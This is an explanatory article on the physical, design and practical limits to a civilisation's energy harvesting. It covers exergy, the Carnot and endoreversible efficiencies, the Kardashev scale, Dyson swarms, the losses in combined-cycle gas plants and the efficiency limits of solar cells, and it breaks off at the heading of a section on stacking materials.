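# Physical and practical limits on how much energy a civilisation can harvest

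## What does it mean to harvest a star's energy, and what counts as a limit?

Thermodynamics, the physics of heat and work, limits how much useful work anyone can draw from an energy source, whether it is a tank of petrol or a star. Engines, solar panels and plants all fall short of this limit because they run at a finite speed and are made of imperfect materials. Engines and solar panels must also be affordable, which lowers their output further.

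An old speculation in astronomy is that a civilisation might one day surround its star with collectors and use nearly all of the light. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts. Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts, or one part in nineteen trillion of the Sun's output. Whether any civilisation could close that gap depends partly on the laws of physics and partly on practical matters, such as how long a collector lasts before it needs replacing.

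### Energy, work and exergy

Boiling a kettle illustrates the difference between energy, power and work. Heating one litre of water from the kitchen's temperature of 20 °C to boiling takes about 335 kilojoules of energy. Power is the rate at which energy flows, measured in watts, or joules per second. A 3,000-watt kettle delivers 335 kilojoules in just under two minutes, while a 1,000-watt kettle needs more than five. Work is energy transferred in an ordered form that can turn a shaft or lift a weight. The electricity entering the kettle can be counted as work, because a motor could use nearly all of it for lifting. With 335 kilojoules of work, you could lift a 70-kilogram person almost 490 metres.

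Once the energy is in the hot water, most of that ability is gone. An ideal engine running between the water and the kitchen could recover only about 39 kilojoules as work, enough to lift the same person 57 metres. This recoverable work is the water's exergy, which Ohio University's *Exergy*, a chapter of engineering course notes, defines as the most work a system can yield in a specified environment. The environment matters because the same litre of boiling water would have no exergy in a room at 100 °C. If the kettle stands overnight, the water cools to the kitchen's temperature, a condition engineers call the dead state. All 335 kilojoules still exist, spread through the air and the walls, but nobody can get work out of them.

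This loss can be calculated from entropy, which loosely measures how widely energy has spread among the microscopic motions of matter. When heat Q flows into a body at temperature T, measured in kelvins from absolute zero, the body's entropy rises by Q/T. As the kettle cools, the water loses about 1,010 joules per kelvin of entropy and the cooler kitchen gains about 1,142, so the total rises by 132. Multiplying that rise by the kitchen's temperature, 293 kelvins, gives 39 kilojoules, the same work the ideal engine would have delivered. Thermopedia, an online encyclopaedia of thermal engineering, gives the general rule as the Gouy–Stodola equation: the work lost in any process equals the temperature of the surroundings times the entropy the process creates.

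### Why there is always waste heat

Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system never falls. An engine that takes heat Qh from a source at temperature Th also takes in entropy of at least Qh/Th. The work it delivers carries no entropy away, and an engine that runs continuously cannot store entropy indefinitely, so it must get rid of the entropy by giving off heat to something colder. If the colder body is at temperature Tc, this waste heat is at least Qh × Tc/Th. At most a share 1 − Tc/Th of the original heat is therefore left for work, which is known as the Carnot limit. With a source at 600 kelvins and surroundings at 300, even a perfect engine gives off half of its heat as waste.

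Real engines create extra entropy through friction and rapid heat transfer, so they waste more heat than an ideal engine would. In a foreword to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), the think tank Ember says that two-thirds of the world's energy supply is wasted as heat. Much of that waste is avoidable in principle, but the useful third also becomes heat later, in brakes, lamps, computers and warm rooms. A civilisation with a steady energy supply must therefore release nearly all of that energy as heat, except what it stores or beams away.

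On Earth, air and water carry heat away from machines. A body in space can cool only by radiating, unless it ejects hot material. A perfectly black surface at temperature T radiates σT^4 watts per square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10^-8 watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. That is 459 watts per square metre at 300 kelvins, about room temperature, and sixteen times as much at 600 kelvins.

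Anyone building a power station in orbit therefore faces a trade-off. A colder radiator lets the engine turn more of its heat into work, but it has to be much larger. Radiating a gigawatt takes about 2.2 square kilometres of black surface at 300 kelvins and only 0.14 at 600. To radiate the Sun's entire output at 300 kelvins, a civilisation would need about 8 × 10^23 square metres, more than a billion times the surface area of the Earth.

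The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that a computer must give off at least kT ln 2 of heat for each bit of information it erases, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. This minimum, called the Landauer limit, is about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature.

### Kardashev's three types

The usual measure of a civilisation's energy use comes from radio astronomy. In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev published a short paper on whether radio telescopes could pick up transmissions from other civilisations. *Qualitative classification of extraterrestrial civilizations* (Ivanov, Beamín and colleagues, 2020) describes his calculation. Kardashev considered a transmitter that sends 300,000 bits per second equally in all directions, to receivers about ten million light years away, a range that includes many other galaxies. The transmitter would need about 4 × 10^26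 watts, close to the Sun's total output. Because the sender's power determined both the range and the data rate, Kardashev classified civilisations by power.

| Type | Kardashev's description, in brief | Power in watts | K on Sagan's later scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Technology close to that of Earth in 1964 | 4 × 10^12 | 0.66 |
| II | Able to harness the energy its own star radiates | 4 × 10^26 | 2.06 |
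| III | In possession of energy on the scale of its galaxy | 4 × 10^37 | 3.16 |

Many later accounts instead define type I as a civilisation that uses all the energy available on its planet. Nielsen (2014), in *What Kardashev Really Said*, traces how that definition developed and points out that it does not appear in the 1964 paper. The difference is large, since sunlight reaches the Earth at about 1.7 × 10^17 watts, more than 40,000 times Kardashev's figure for type I. Even Ivanov and colleagues use the phrase "all energy of its planet" for the smaller figure.

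Nielsen also notes that in the paper, types II and III transmit, while type I civilisations such as ours listen. Ćirković (2016), in *Kardashev's Classification at 50+*, likewise reads the scheme as a practical guide to what a search might find, not a deep theory of alien intelligence. Kardashev also projected that if humanity's power use grew by one percent a year, it would reach type II in about 3,200 years and type III in about 5,800. This made the larger figures look less outlandish, but the types are still categories of detectable transmitter and don't imply that civilisations ought to climb from one to the next or usually do. Popular use has moved far from this and treats the scale as a goal. According to Scientific American's *What is the Kardashev scale, and can we climb it?*, Elon Musk has said several times that humanity should become at least a type II civilisation.

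Three types are too few for most purposes, since enormous gaps separate them. In 1973 the astronomer Carl Sagan proposed decimal steps, with type 1.0 at 10^16 watts, type 1.1 at 10^17 and so on, so that each tenth of a type stands for a factor of ten in power. As a formula, with P in watts:

K = (log10 P − 6) / 10

The Energy Institute puts world energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules (6 × 10^20 joules), an average of about 1.9 × 10^13 watts. Rounding to 2 × 10^13 gives a logarithm of 13.3 and a K of 0.73 for humanity. The Sun's output of 3.8 × 10^26 watts has a logarithm of 26.58, which gives a K of 2.06.

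The scale is logarithmic, so large differences in power can look small. Humanity's score of 0.73 is about a third of the Sun's 2.06, but humanity uses only about 0.000000000005 percent as much power as the Sun emits. A civilisation that caught all of its star's light and wasted 99 percent of it would still score 1.86. Comparing watts therefore gives a better sense of how much practical limits matter than comparing values of K.

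The threshold for type II is also not sharp. Ćirković observes that most stars are dimmer than the Sun, so a civilisation around a small red star could use all of its light and still fall far short of 4 × 10^26 watts. Nielsen asks whether the energy must come from the civilisation's own star or only match a star's output. Fusion reactors on a vast scale would qualify only under the second reading. Type II is commonly defined as using power on the scale of a star's whole output, which leaves the source open, though nearly all the detailed proposals rely on starlight.

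### The Dyson swarm

Kardashev's own example of a type II project was the Dyson sphere, named after the physicist Freeman Dyson, who suggested in 1960 that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with structures that absorb the light. Dyson had in mind a loose collection of objects, each on its own orbit, and thought the solid shell that illustrators often draw was mechanically impossible. In this arrangement, called a Dyson swarm, a very large number of separate collectors together catch much of the star's light.

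A swarm's covering fraction is the total area of its collectors divided by the area of a sphere at their distance from the star. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, that sphere has an area of about 2.8 × 10^23 square metres, some 550 million times the surface area of the Earth. A civilisation could start with a handful of collectors and add more for as long as it had the materials and wanted to. The energy they absorb must leave again, mostly as infrared radiation, so astronomers look for swarms by their heat. The amount of light a swarm catches does not by itself determine how much useful power it would yield.

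### Three kinds of ceiling

"Limit" can mean several things, and a wind turbine illustrates the differences. The Ohio University notes describe a real home turbine in Athens, Ohio, with a rotor 3.53 metres across. In a wind of 10 metres per second, the air passing through the area the rotor sweeps carries 5.79 kilowatts of kinetic energy. All of it is exergy, so 5.79 kilowatts is the physical ceiling, the most that any device could extract.

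An open rotor cannot reach that figure. To take all the energy, it would have to stop the air, which would then block the wind behind it. If the rotor slows the air by a fraction a as it passes through the blades, the rotor captures a share of the energy equal to 4a(1 − a)^2. This share peaks at 16/27, or 59.3 percent, when a is one third. This maximum, called the Betz limit, gives the turbine a design ceiling of about 3.4 kilowatts. A design ceiling is the most that any device of a given kind could achieve, however well built.

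The owner gets even less, because bearings rub, the generator's wiring heats up, and longer or better-shaped blades cost more than the extra electricity is worth. The practical limit is the most that a device can achieve given the constraints of speed, materials, cost, upkeep and inherited design. The notes give no figure for this limit and describe actual use only as "much less" than the Betz value. They also show how much the site matters. The power in wind rises with the cube of its speed, so at the town's average of 3.11 metres per second the same circle of air carries only 174 watts, and the other two limits fall in proportion.

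The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better bearings or cheaper blades raise the practical limit towards the design ceiling. Exceeding the design ceiling requires a different kind of machine, such as a rotor inside a funnel-shaped duct. No invention will raise the physical ceiling. People discussing very advanced civilisations often mistake the weaknesses of present-day machines for laws of nature, or wrongly assume that someone will eventually build whatever physics allows.

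Past growth is a poor guide to which limit a civilisation would meet first. *Kardashev's Conundrum* (Gurovich, 2026) fitted curves to world energy data from 1965 to 2024 and found that a straight line and an exponential growing at 2.01 percent a year matched the record equally well. The exponential would reach the Sun's output in roughly 1,500 years. The straight line would take 1.6 × 10^15 years, more than 100,000 times the age of the universe. Gurovich rules out sustained exponential growth because of waste heat and finite resources, and concludes that type II is probably out of reach. Ruling out exponential growth is reasonable for a civilisation confined to one planet. But the conclusion about type II needs more support than curve-fitting, because six decades of data on coal, oil and gas are weak evidence of what collectors in space could do.

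Practical limits might slightly lower a civilisation's energy use, delay its growth, or stop it altogether, and we need evidence to tell which. Collectors that waste most of the light they catch would provide less power than the star gives off, but still trillions of times what humanity uses now. Collectors that take a long time to generate as much energy as it took to make them would delay the project, perhaps by millennia. If collectors broke down faster than anyone could replace them, or if materials ran out early, the swarm would stop growing while it was still small.

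## Why do engines deliver less than the Carnot limit allows?

The most efficient gas-fired power station on record turns about 64 percent of its fuel's heat into electricity. An ideal engine with a heat source as hot as the gas entering the station's turbine could reach about 85 percent. Part of the gap exists because a real engine has to run at a useful speed. The rest comes from how turbines take in heat, the metals in their blades and the cost of building them larger.

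### Why a perfect engine delivers no power

In each cycle, a heat engine takes in heat Qh at temperature Th and must give off enough waste heat Qc at Tc to carry away the entropy that came with it. If the cycle also creates entropy S, the waste heat must carry that away too, so Qc/Tc = Qh/Th + S. The work W is Qh − Qc, which gives

W = Qh(1 − Tc/Th) − Tc × S

The first term is the Carnot limit, and the second is the work lost by creating entropy, as in the Gouy–Stodola equation. An engine reaches the limit only if it creates no entropy, which is difficult because heat flowing from a hotter body to a colder one creates entropy. When heat Q passes from a source at 1,200 kelvins into a gas at 900 kelvins, the source loses Q/1,200 of entropy and the gas gains Q/900, which is a third more. The two amounts are equal only if the source and the gas are at the same temperature, but then no heat flows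 between them.

In the ideal engine that the French engineer Sadi Carnot described in 1824, the temperature difference between the fire and the fluid is vanishingly small. Suppose a boiler transfers 2 megawatts of heat for every kelvin of difference. A difference of 300 kelvins transfers 600 megawatts, but a thousandth of a kelvin transfers only 2 kilowatts. An engine that approaches the Carnot limit this way therefore takes longer and longer to absorb its heat. At the limit, a cycle takes forever and the engine produces no power.

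### The efficiency at greatest power

In *Efficiency of a Carnot engine at maximum power output* (1975), Curzon and Ahlborn worked out the efficiency of an engine running at the maximum power its heat exchangers allow. Two journals rejected the idea before the American Journal of Physics accepted it. The two physicists recalled in *Maximum Power Efficiency* (2025) that the referee found no error but "had doubts about the relevance of this result". The French physicist Jacques Yvon had already presented a similar analysis in the 1950s, which attracted little notice for twenty years, according to *Continuity and boundary conditions in thermodynamics* (2014).

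In a slightly simplified version of their model, an engine has two heat exchangers. One admits heat from the source at Gh watts per kelvin of temperature difference, and the other releases heat to the surroundings at Gc watts per kelvin. The working fluid, such as steam, takes in heat at a temperature x, below Th, and gives it off at y, above Tc. The heat flows are

qh = Gh(Th − x) and qc = Gc(y − Tc)

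In this model, the engine creates entropy only in the exchangers and is reversible inside, hence the name "endoreversible". The fluid must then give off as much entropy as it takes in, so qh/x = qc/y. The engine's efficiency is 1 − y/x, the Carnot limit for the fluid's own temperatures.

Let r stand for y/x. Replacing y with rx and qc with r × qh in the heat-flow equations, then solving for x, gives

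qh = G(Th − Tc/r), where G = GhGc/(Gh + Gc)

Power is the heat intake multiplied by the efficiency:

P = G(Th − Tc/r)(1 − r)

The power is zero at r = 1, where the fluid stays at one temperature and does no work. It is also zero at r = Tc/Th, where the engine reaches the Carnot limit but takes in no heat. Between these values, the power peaks where its derivative, G(Tc/r² − Th), is zero, which happens at r = √(Tc/Th). The endoreversible efficiency is therefore

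η = 1 − √(Tc/Th)

The conductances Gh and Gc have dropped out, leaving only the two outside temperatures. For a source at 1,200 kelvins and surroundings at 300, the endoreversible efficiency is 50 percent and the Carnot limit is 75. If G is 1 megawatt per kelvin, the engine has these options:

| Efficiency | Heat taken in (MW) | Power delivered (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 700 | 280 |
| 50% | 600 | 300 |
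| 60% | 450 | 270 |
| 70% | 200 | 140 |
| 74% | 46 | 34 |
| 75% | 0 | 0 |

Power falls slowly at first as efficiency rises above 50 percent. At 60 percent, the engine delivers a tenth less power but burns a quarter less fuel, which is worthwhile if fuel is expensive. The owner could also buy larger heat exchangers. Doubling both conductances would let the engine deliver the same 300 megawatts at 69.5 percent efficiency. The trade-off between power and efficiency therefore holds only for an engine of a given size, and a builder can recover much of the lost efficiency by paying for more hardware. Where heat is free and hardware is expensive, as might be the case for a solar engine in orbit, the best operating point is closer to maximum power, although engines that exchange heat by radiation follow a different formula.

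### A benchmark that real plants can beat

Curzon and Ahlborn compared their formula with three power stations: a coal plant at West Thurrock in England, a CANDU nuclear reactor in Canada and a geothermal plant at Larderello in Italy.

| Power station | Source and surroundings (°C) | Carnot limit | Endoreversible efficiency | Observed efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Thurrock, coal | 565 and 25 | 64.4% | 40.4% | 36% |
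| CANDU, nuclear | 300 and 25 | 48.0% | 27.9% | 30% |
| Larderello, geothermal | 250 and 80 | 32.5% | 17.8% | 16% |

They concluded that the formula describes existing engines well, and it is certainly much closer to the measured efficiencies than the Carnot limit is. But three plants are a small sample, and CANDU exceeds the endoreversible figure. No law prevents this, because an engine that gives up some power can be more efficient, as the 60 percent option above illustrates. The endoreversible efficiency is a benchmark for engines running at maximum power, not a bound on efficiency.

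Cui and Dong (2025), in *Finite-Time Thermodynamics Perspective into Nuclear Power Plant Heat Cycle*, made a larger comparison, using temperatures and outputs for 77 reactors, from the 1950s to designs not yet built. Obninsk, the first Soviet nuclear power station, turned 30 megawatts of heat into 5 megawatts of electricity, an efficiency of 17 percent, against an endoreversible efficiency of 28 percent. The EPR, a modern European design, turns 4,590 megawatts of heat into 1,770 megawatts of electricity, or 39 percent, against an endoreversible efficiency of 30 percent. All seven third-generation water-cooled reactors in the data exceed their endoreversible efficiencies.

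In feedwater heating, operators divert some steam from the turbine to warm the water returning to the boiler, so the plant takes in heat at a higher average temperature and gets closer to the Carnot limit. Cui and Dong modelled a Chinese gas-cooled reactor without feedwater heating and got efficiencies of 10 to 30 percent. The real plant reaches about 40 percent, partly because it uses feedwater heating.

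For engines in which each stroke creates entropy in inverse proportion to its duration, they also quote an efficiency at maximum power between ηC/2 and ηC/(2 − ηC), where ηC is the Carnot limit. For the EPR's temperatures, that is 25 to 34 percent. The EPR's efficiency of 39 percent is above this range, so it is a poor example of an engine tuned for maximum power.

### Can a cleverer engine escape the trade-off?

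The endoreversible model covers only one type of engine with one law of heat flow. A different design might take in heat quickly yet create almost no entropy. Classical thermodynamics cannot rule this out, because time does not appear in its laws. In 2011 Giuliano Benenti, Keiji Saito and Giulio Casati showed that the usual equations and the second law do not forbid a thermoelectric device in a magnetic field from reaching the Carnot limit while delivering useful power.

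Shiraishi, Saito and Tasaki (2016), in *Universal trade-off relation between power and efficiency for heat engines*, closed that opening for ordinary engines. They proved that any flow of heat creates at least a certain amount of entropy. For an engine whose cycle takes time τ,

(Qh + Qc)² ≤ τ × Θ × S

Here Θ is a finite quantity that depends on how readily the engine exchanges energy with its surroundings, and it grows in proportion to the engine's size. (Boltzmann's constant is included in Θ.) Moving the same heat in half the time at least doubles the minimum entropy. Since the engine's efficiency η falls short of the Carnot limit by Tc × S/Qh, the inequality also restricts power:

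P ≤ (Θ/Tc) × η × (ηC − η)

As η approaches ηC, the last factor approaches zero, and so must the power. The endoreversible engine behaves the same way because its power can be written as G × Th × η(ηC − η)/(1 − η), which contains the same two factors. In both cases a larger engine can come closer to the Carnot limit at a given power, but no engine of finite size can reach it.

The proof assumes that the engine obeys classical mechanics and that its interaction with the heat source and surroundings is Markovian, meaning that the effect at each moment depends only on the present state. These assumptions cover almost any practical engine. *Hierarchy of entropy production and thermodynamic trade-off relations in non-Markovian systems* (2026) relaxes the second assumption and derives an inequality of the same form for surroundings with memory. *Exact bound of power-efficiency trade-off in finite-time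 thermodynamic cycles* (2025) makes the trade-off more precise by giving the greatest power available at any chosen efficiency when each stroke creates entropy in inverse proportion to its duration. Zhai (2026), in *Geometric Formulation of Power-Efficiency Bounds in Carnot-like Engines*, found the exact trade-off when the entropy depends on the duration raised to some other exponent.

Physicists have nevertheless proposed ways round the trade-off. One uses a working substance at a critical point, such as the one at which a liquid and its vapour become indistinguishable. Another relies on a special coupling between the engine's parts. Pietzonka and Seifert (2017), in *Universal trade-off between power, efficiency, and constancy in steady-state heat engines*, showed what such schemes cost in engines that run continuously, such as thermoelectric generators. Their inequality includes the steadiness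 of the output:

P × η/(ηC − η) × kTc/Δ ≤ 1/2

Here Δ measures how much the power fluctuates, defined as the variance of the power averaged over a long time, multiplied by that time. An engine can approach the Carnot limit at useful power only if Δ grows without bound. Pietzonka and Seifert demonstrated this with a model solar cell containing a single quantum dot, a speck of semiconductor that holds one electron at a time. Speeding up the electron's jumps brought the cell towards the Carnot limit at finite power, and the fluctuations grew as predicted.

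For large machines this restriction is very weak. If a steady one-gigawatt engine has an efficiency of 60 percent and a Carnot limit of 80 percent, the inequality requires its output, averaged over one second, to fluctuate by at least about five millionths of a watt. Any real plant fluctuates far more than that, so the need for a steady output does not explain why power stations fall short of the Carnot limit. Pietzonka and Seifert warned that their proof does not apply directly to engines driven in cycles.

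Quantum mechanics offers a more serious exception. In a classical engine whose parts interact only with their neighbours, the rate of energy exchange with the surroundings grows in proportion to the number of parts, N. If quantum effects make the parts act collectively, the rate can grow as N². The gap between the engine's efficiency and the Carnot limit could then shrink as 1/N while its power grew in proportion to N. *Superconducting-like heat current* (2020) predicted this kind of effect from quantum coherence, in which a system occupies a combination of several states at once.

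Toma, Noguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Carnot Efficiency at Finite Power*, designed an engine that might approach the Carnot limit in a laboratory while still producing power. Two microwave cavities share N photons, and a superconducting circuit element with two energy levels lets the photons cross between the cavities in pairs. The element alternates between a hot and a cold environment, and an applied microwave signal carries off the work. In simulations with 2 to 15 photons, the power grew in proportion to N, while the gap between the engine's efficiency and the Carnot limit shrank roughly as 1/N.

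Nobody has built the engine yet, and the design assumes that each cycle finishes before the cavities lose their photons or the circuit loses its coherence. A typical microwave photon in such a circuit carries a few times 10^-24 joules, so the engine would be no use as a power source. The design suggests that the trade-off of Shiraishi and colleagues limits classical engines but not every engine that physics allows, though nobody knows how to build a power station that exploits the exception.

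### Where a gas-fired power station loses its work

The most efficient large heat engines today are combined-cycle plants. A compressor squeezes air into a chamber where natural gas burns, and the hot gas spins a turbine. The exhaust is still hot enough to make steam, which drives a second turbine. Guinness World Records' *Most efficient combined cycle power plant* gives the record as 64.18 percent, verified in May 2024 at Keadby 2 in Lincolnshire, England. Siemens Energy, which made the gas turbine, gives the plant's power as 849 megawatts. The plant must therefore burn gas at a rate of about 1,323 megawatts, of which about 474 become waste heat.

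The rough budget below for those 474 megawatts assumes a gas turbine inlet temperature of about 1,600 °C, a compression ratio of 22 to 1 and surrounding air at 15 °C. *Combined Cycle Technology Trends* (Gülen, 2019) gives that inlet temperature for the most advanced class of gas turbines and uses that compression ratio as an example. *How realistic are combined cycle efficiency targets?* (Gülen) estimates how well the gas and steam turbines must each perform for a plant to reach 63 or 65 percent efficiency, and the budget uses those estimates to divide the losses between them.

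| Cause of loss | Share of fuel heat | Megawatts at Keadby 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Carnot limit between 1,600 °C and 15 °C | 15.4% | 204 |
| Taking in heat below the peak temperature | 8.8% | 117 |
| Gas turbine: blade cooling, friction, combustor losses | 5.7% | 75 |
| Steam side: heat exchangers, steam turbine, condenser | 5.9% | 78 |
| Total | 35.8% | 474 |

The largest loss would remain even in an ideal engine with a source at 1,600 °C. The second loss arises because the compressed air enters the combustor at only about 420 °C and warms as the fuel burns. The gas therefore absorbs heat at an average of about 920 °C, which lowers the efficiency limit from 84.6 to 75.8 percent, the design ceiling for a combined-cycle plant of this kind. According to an article on the modern combined cycle in Turbomachinery International, this gap exists because it is nearly impossible to supply heat at a constant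 temperature.

These first two losses can also be traced to burning the fuel. Almost all of the energy in natural gas is exergy, but burning the gas turns it into heat, which is only partly exergy. In *Energy and exergy analysis of the 1220MW natural gas-fired Hamitabat combined cycle*, Topal and Tanbay (2023) found that the combustion chamber caused 78 percent of the exergy destruction in a Turkish plant with an efficiency of 59.7 percent. Incomplete combustion contributes little, because a well-run gas turbine burns nearly all of its fuel. Fuel cells avoid this loss by making electricity without burning the fuel, but they have other losses of their own.

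**Blade temperature.** Hotter gas would raise the Carnot limit, but 1,600 °C is already above the melting point of the nickel alloys used in turbine blades. To keep the blades from melting, air from the compressor flows through them and over their surfaces. Compressing that air takes work, and the air cools the hot gas it mixes with. Gülen says the gas cools by about 110 °C before it reaches the first rotating blades. Better alloys, ceramic parts and heat-resistant coatings all reduce the air needed. Above a certain point, though, heating the gas further brings little benefit. Combustion losses shrink as the gas gets hotter, but cooling losses grow, and *Exergy Analysis of Combined Cycles* identifies the balance between them as the main influence on how efficiency changes with inlet temperature.

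Pollution sets another limit on temperature. At around 1,700 °C, nitrogen oxide formation rises exponentially. One manufacturer planning a turbine that hot had to consider feeding exhaust gas back into the combustor, which would make the plant more complex and expensive.

**Friction and leakage.** The gas turbine in Gülen's example is 41.4 percent efficient on its own. Removing all friction, leakage and blade cooling would raise this to about 53.4 percent, with the largest gains in the path of the hot gas. The ideal cycle would reach 58.7 percent, and Gülen attributes the remaining 5.3 points to unavoidable losses in the combustor. Compressors have little room for improvement, since the best already exceed 93 percent efficiency by the usual engineering measure. A combined-cycle plant would gain less than the gas turbine alone, because some of the energy lost in the turbine leaves in the exhaust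 and helps to make steam.

**Heat exchangers and cost.** On the steam side, a boiler of finite size needs a temperature difference between exhaust and steam, as in the endoreversible model. More tubes would reduce the difference but cost more. Hotter steam would also help, since the steam is at about 600 °C and the exhaust of the latest gas turbines is at about 650 °C. But at these temperatures and pressures, the tubes and pipes must be made of costly alloys. Record plants benefit from plentiful cold water for their condensers, which many sites lack or cannot use under environmental rules. *Conventional and advanced exergetic analyses applied to a combined cycle power plant* therefore treats some exergy destruction as unavoidable at any given stage of technology, for technical or economic reasons.

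An expensive renovation can make an old plant much more efficient. Hamitabat reached its 59.7 percent after one that cost €520 million. Gains among the most efficient plants are smaller. A plant at Irsching in Bavaria set a record of 60.75 percent in 2011, according to *Efficiency record of combined cycle power plant* (2011), and GE reports 62.22 percent at Bouchain in France in 2016. Keadby 2 exceeded Bouchain's figure by about two points eight years later. These are full-load figures, and Gülen calculates that average efficiency over a realistic pattern of use is several points lower.

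Forecasts of where progress will stop have been too pessimistic. In 2015 Gülen put the upper limit on efficiency at about 63 percent. He acknowledged that experts had made embarrassing mistakes before, such as a committee's judgement in 1941 that gas turbines were hardly feasible for aeroplanes, three years before jets were in combat. Another article in Turbomachinery International suggested that real plants could reach no more than about 82.5 percent of the ideal efficiency for their turbine temperature. On the assumptions used here, Keadby 2 reaches about 85 percent of its ideal, and the figure would be about 83.5 percent even if its turbine ran at 1,700 °C.

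However, the design's maximum efficiency has not changed. At 1,600 °C and the same compression ratio, an ideal combined-cycle plant would produce only 18 percent more electricity than Keadby 2 from the same fuel. Larger gains would require hotter gas, a different cycle or a device that does not burn its fuel.

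## How much of sunlight can a machine turn into work?

Sunlight comes from a surface at nearly 6,000 kelvins, more than three times as hot as the gas entering the best turbines. The Carnot limit for a source that hot, with surroundings at 300 kelvins, is 95 percent. A typical solar panel turns about a fifth of the light into electricity, and the best panel yet measured turns about a third. Most of the gap comes from the way solar cells absorb light, though a little exists because light carries more entropy than heat passed on by contact.

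### The entropy of light

Light from a black surface at temperature T carries a third more entropy than the same energy Q passed on as heat by contact at that temperature, which carries Q/T. The extra third can be derived by slowly warming an empty box from absolute zero. At temperature T, the radiation inside has an energy of aT⁴ per cubic metre, where a is a constant. Warming the box by dT adds energy 4aT³dT per cubic metre, and dividing by T gives the added entropy, 4aT²dT. Adding this up from zero to T gives (4/3)aT³, a third more than the energy divided by T, because the earlier joules were added at lower temperatures, where each joule brings more entropy.

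Light leaving through a small hole in the box has the same ratio of entropy to energy. Each square metre of a black surface therefore emits σT⁴ watts of energy and (4/3)σT³ watts per kelvin of entropy. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, traces the factor of 4/3 to the pressure of radiation and warns that some publications leave it out. The surface loses only σT³ of entropy as it cools, so a star shining into empty space creates the remaining (1/3)σT³ before its light reaches any collector.

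Suppose a collector at temperature Tc absorbs light from a black source at Th. The collector also glows, so its net gain is σ(Th⁴ − Tc⁴) of power and (4/3)σ(Th³ − Tc³) of entropy each second. The waste heat is at least Tc times this entropy, and the rest can be work. Dividing the work by the incoming power, σTh⁴, gives

η = 1 − (4/3)(Tc/Th) + (1/3)(Tc/Th)⁴

Ryszard Petela published this expression in 1964, but it is now usually called the Landsberg limit, after Peter Landsberg, who developed the theory with a colleague in 1980. For a source at 6,000 kelvins and surroundings at 300, Tc/Th is 0.05. The second term subtracts 6.7 percent and the third adds back about two millionths, which leaves a physical ceiling of 93.3 percent for a single collector.

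### Why the direction of the light matters

The formula assumes that light reaches the collector equally from all directions, as if the Sun filled its whole sky. Wright points out that this is wrong for an ordinary solar panel. Seen from the Earth, the Sun is a disc half a degree wide, so it delivers about 1/46,000 of the light it would if it filled the sky.

A simple solar engine shows how much this can cost. Sunlight heats a black absorber to temperature T, and a perfect engine runs between the absorber and the surroundings. If the Sun fills the absorber's sky, the share of light turned into work is

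η = [1 − (T/Th)⁴](1 − Tc/T)

The machine's maximum efficiency is the share of the light that the absorber does not radiate away again, multiplied by the engine's Carnot limit. A hotter absorber raises the Carnot limit but radiates away more of the light. Buddhiraju, Santhanam and Fan (2017), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Energy Harvesting from Outgoing Thermal Radiation*, put the best temperature at 2,544 kelvins. At that temperature, the absorber radiates away about 3 percent of the light and the engine converts 88 percent of the rest into work, for a total of 85.4 percent.

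To reach that figure, a builder needs mirrors or lenses that surround the absorber with images of the Sun. Without them, a black plate at the Earth's distance, insulated at the back, produces the most work at about 348 kelvins, where it converts about 5 percent of the sunlight. The yield is low because the plate gains light from a tiny patch of sky but loses heat to the whole sky.

The last term of the Landsberg formula also changes for a panel without mirrors. Buddhiraju and colleagues calculated that if the panel can draw heat from surroundings at 300 kelvins and radiate it to cold space, that flow alone could provide up to 153 watts of work per square metre. The total could exceed the power of the sunlight falling on the panel, because some of the energy would come from the warm surroundings, which a free-floating collector lacks.

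### Why one material can use only about a third

Solar cells turn light into electricity without a hot absorber. They are made of semiconductors, in which an electron must gain a minimum energy, called the band gap, before it can move freely and drive a current. Light arrives in packets called photons, and a photon with more energy than the band gap can free one electron. Physicists measure these energies in electronvolts. One electronvolt is the energy an electron gains when it moves across a voltage of one volt.

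In 1961 William Shockley and Hans Queisser calculated the most that a cell with a single absorbing material could deliver. Their method, called detailed balance, starts from the fact that a material that absorbs light of some wavelength must also emit at that wavelength. Lee (2026), in *Transition Metal Dichalcogenides Multijunction Solar Cells Toward the Multicolor Limit*, sets out the equations in modern form. For unconcentrated light from a black Sun at 6,000 kelvins, and an ideal cell at 300 kelvins with a band gap of 1.3 electronvolts and a mirror behind it, the standard calculation gives this budget:

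| Where the energy goes | Share of sunlight |
|---|---|
| Photons too weak to free an electron | 28.7% |
| Excess photon energy turned into heat | 28.2% |
| Re-emission, including the voltage it costs | 12.1% |
| Electricity | 31.0% |

In a solar cell with a band gap of 1.3 electronvolts, infrared light with a wavelength beyond about 950 nanometres frees no electrons, however bright it is, because each photon has too little energy.

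A blue photon might carry 2.8 electronvolts, which is 1.5 more than it takes to free an electron. It still frees only one, and that electron loses the excess energy to the crystal as heat within about a trillionth of a second. A material with a wider band gap would waste less of the blue light but absorb less of the red. The best compromise is a gap of about 1.3 electronvolts.

**Re-emission.** A freed electron can also fall back and emit a photon. The rate at which this happens nearly triples with every extra 26 millivolts of cell voltage. At 1.05 volts the ideal cell emits as many photons as it absorbs, so it delivers no current. At 0.96 volts, where it produces the most power, it loses under 3 percent of its electrons this way, but each remaining electron delivers only 0.96 of the 1.3 electronvolts it gained. The cell loses about 1 percent of the sunlight's energy through the lost electrons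 and 11 percent through the lower voltage.

This resembles the trade-off between power and efficiency in heat engines. *Heat meets light on the nanoscale* (2016) connects the two through entropy, which a cell creates most slowly when it delivers no current.

Emitting light is therefore a sign of a good cell. In a poor one, most electrons fall back at defects and release only heat, which lowers the voltage further. By Lee's formula, a cell loses another 0.12 volts if only one percent of the returning electrons produce light that escapes.

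At ground level, the limit for an ideal material is slightly higher, at 33.7 percent, because the atmosphere filters out infrared light that the cell could not have used. Silicon's limit is 29.4 percent, the figure cited in *Highlights of mainstream solar cell efficiencies in 2025*, because its band gap is a little too narrow and its electrons lose energy in collisions with one another. The Chinese manufacturer LONGi (2026) gives the ideal material's 33.7 percent as the limit for silicon. In orbit, the limit for an ideal material is back near 31 percent, but sunlight is about a third stronger, so each square metre could still deliver more power.

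### Stacking materials and concentrating light

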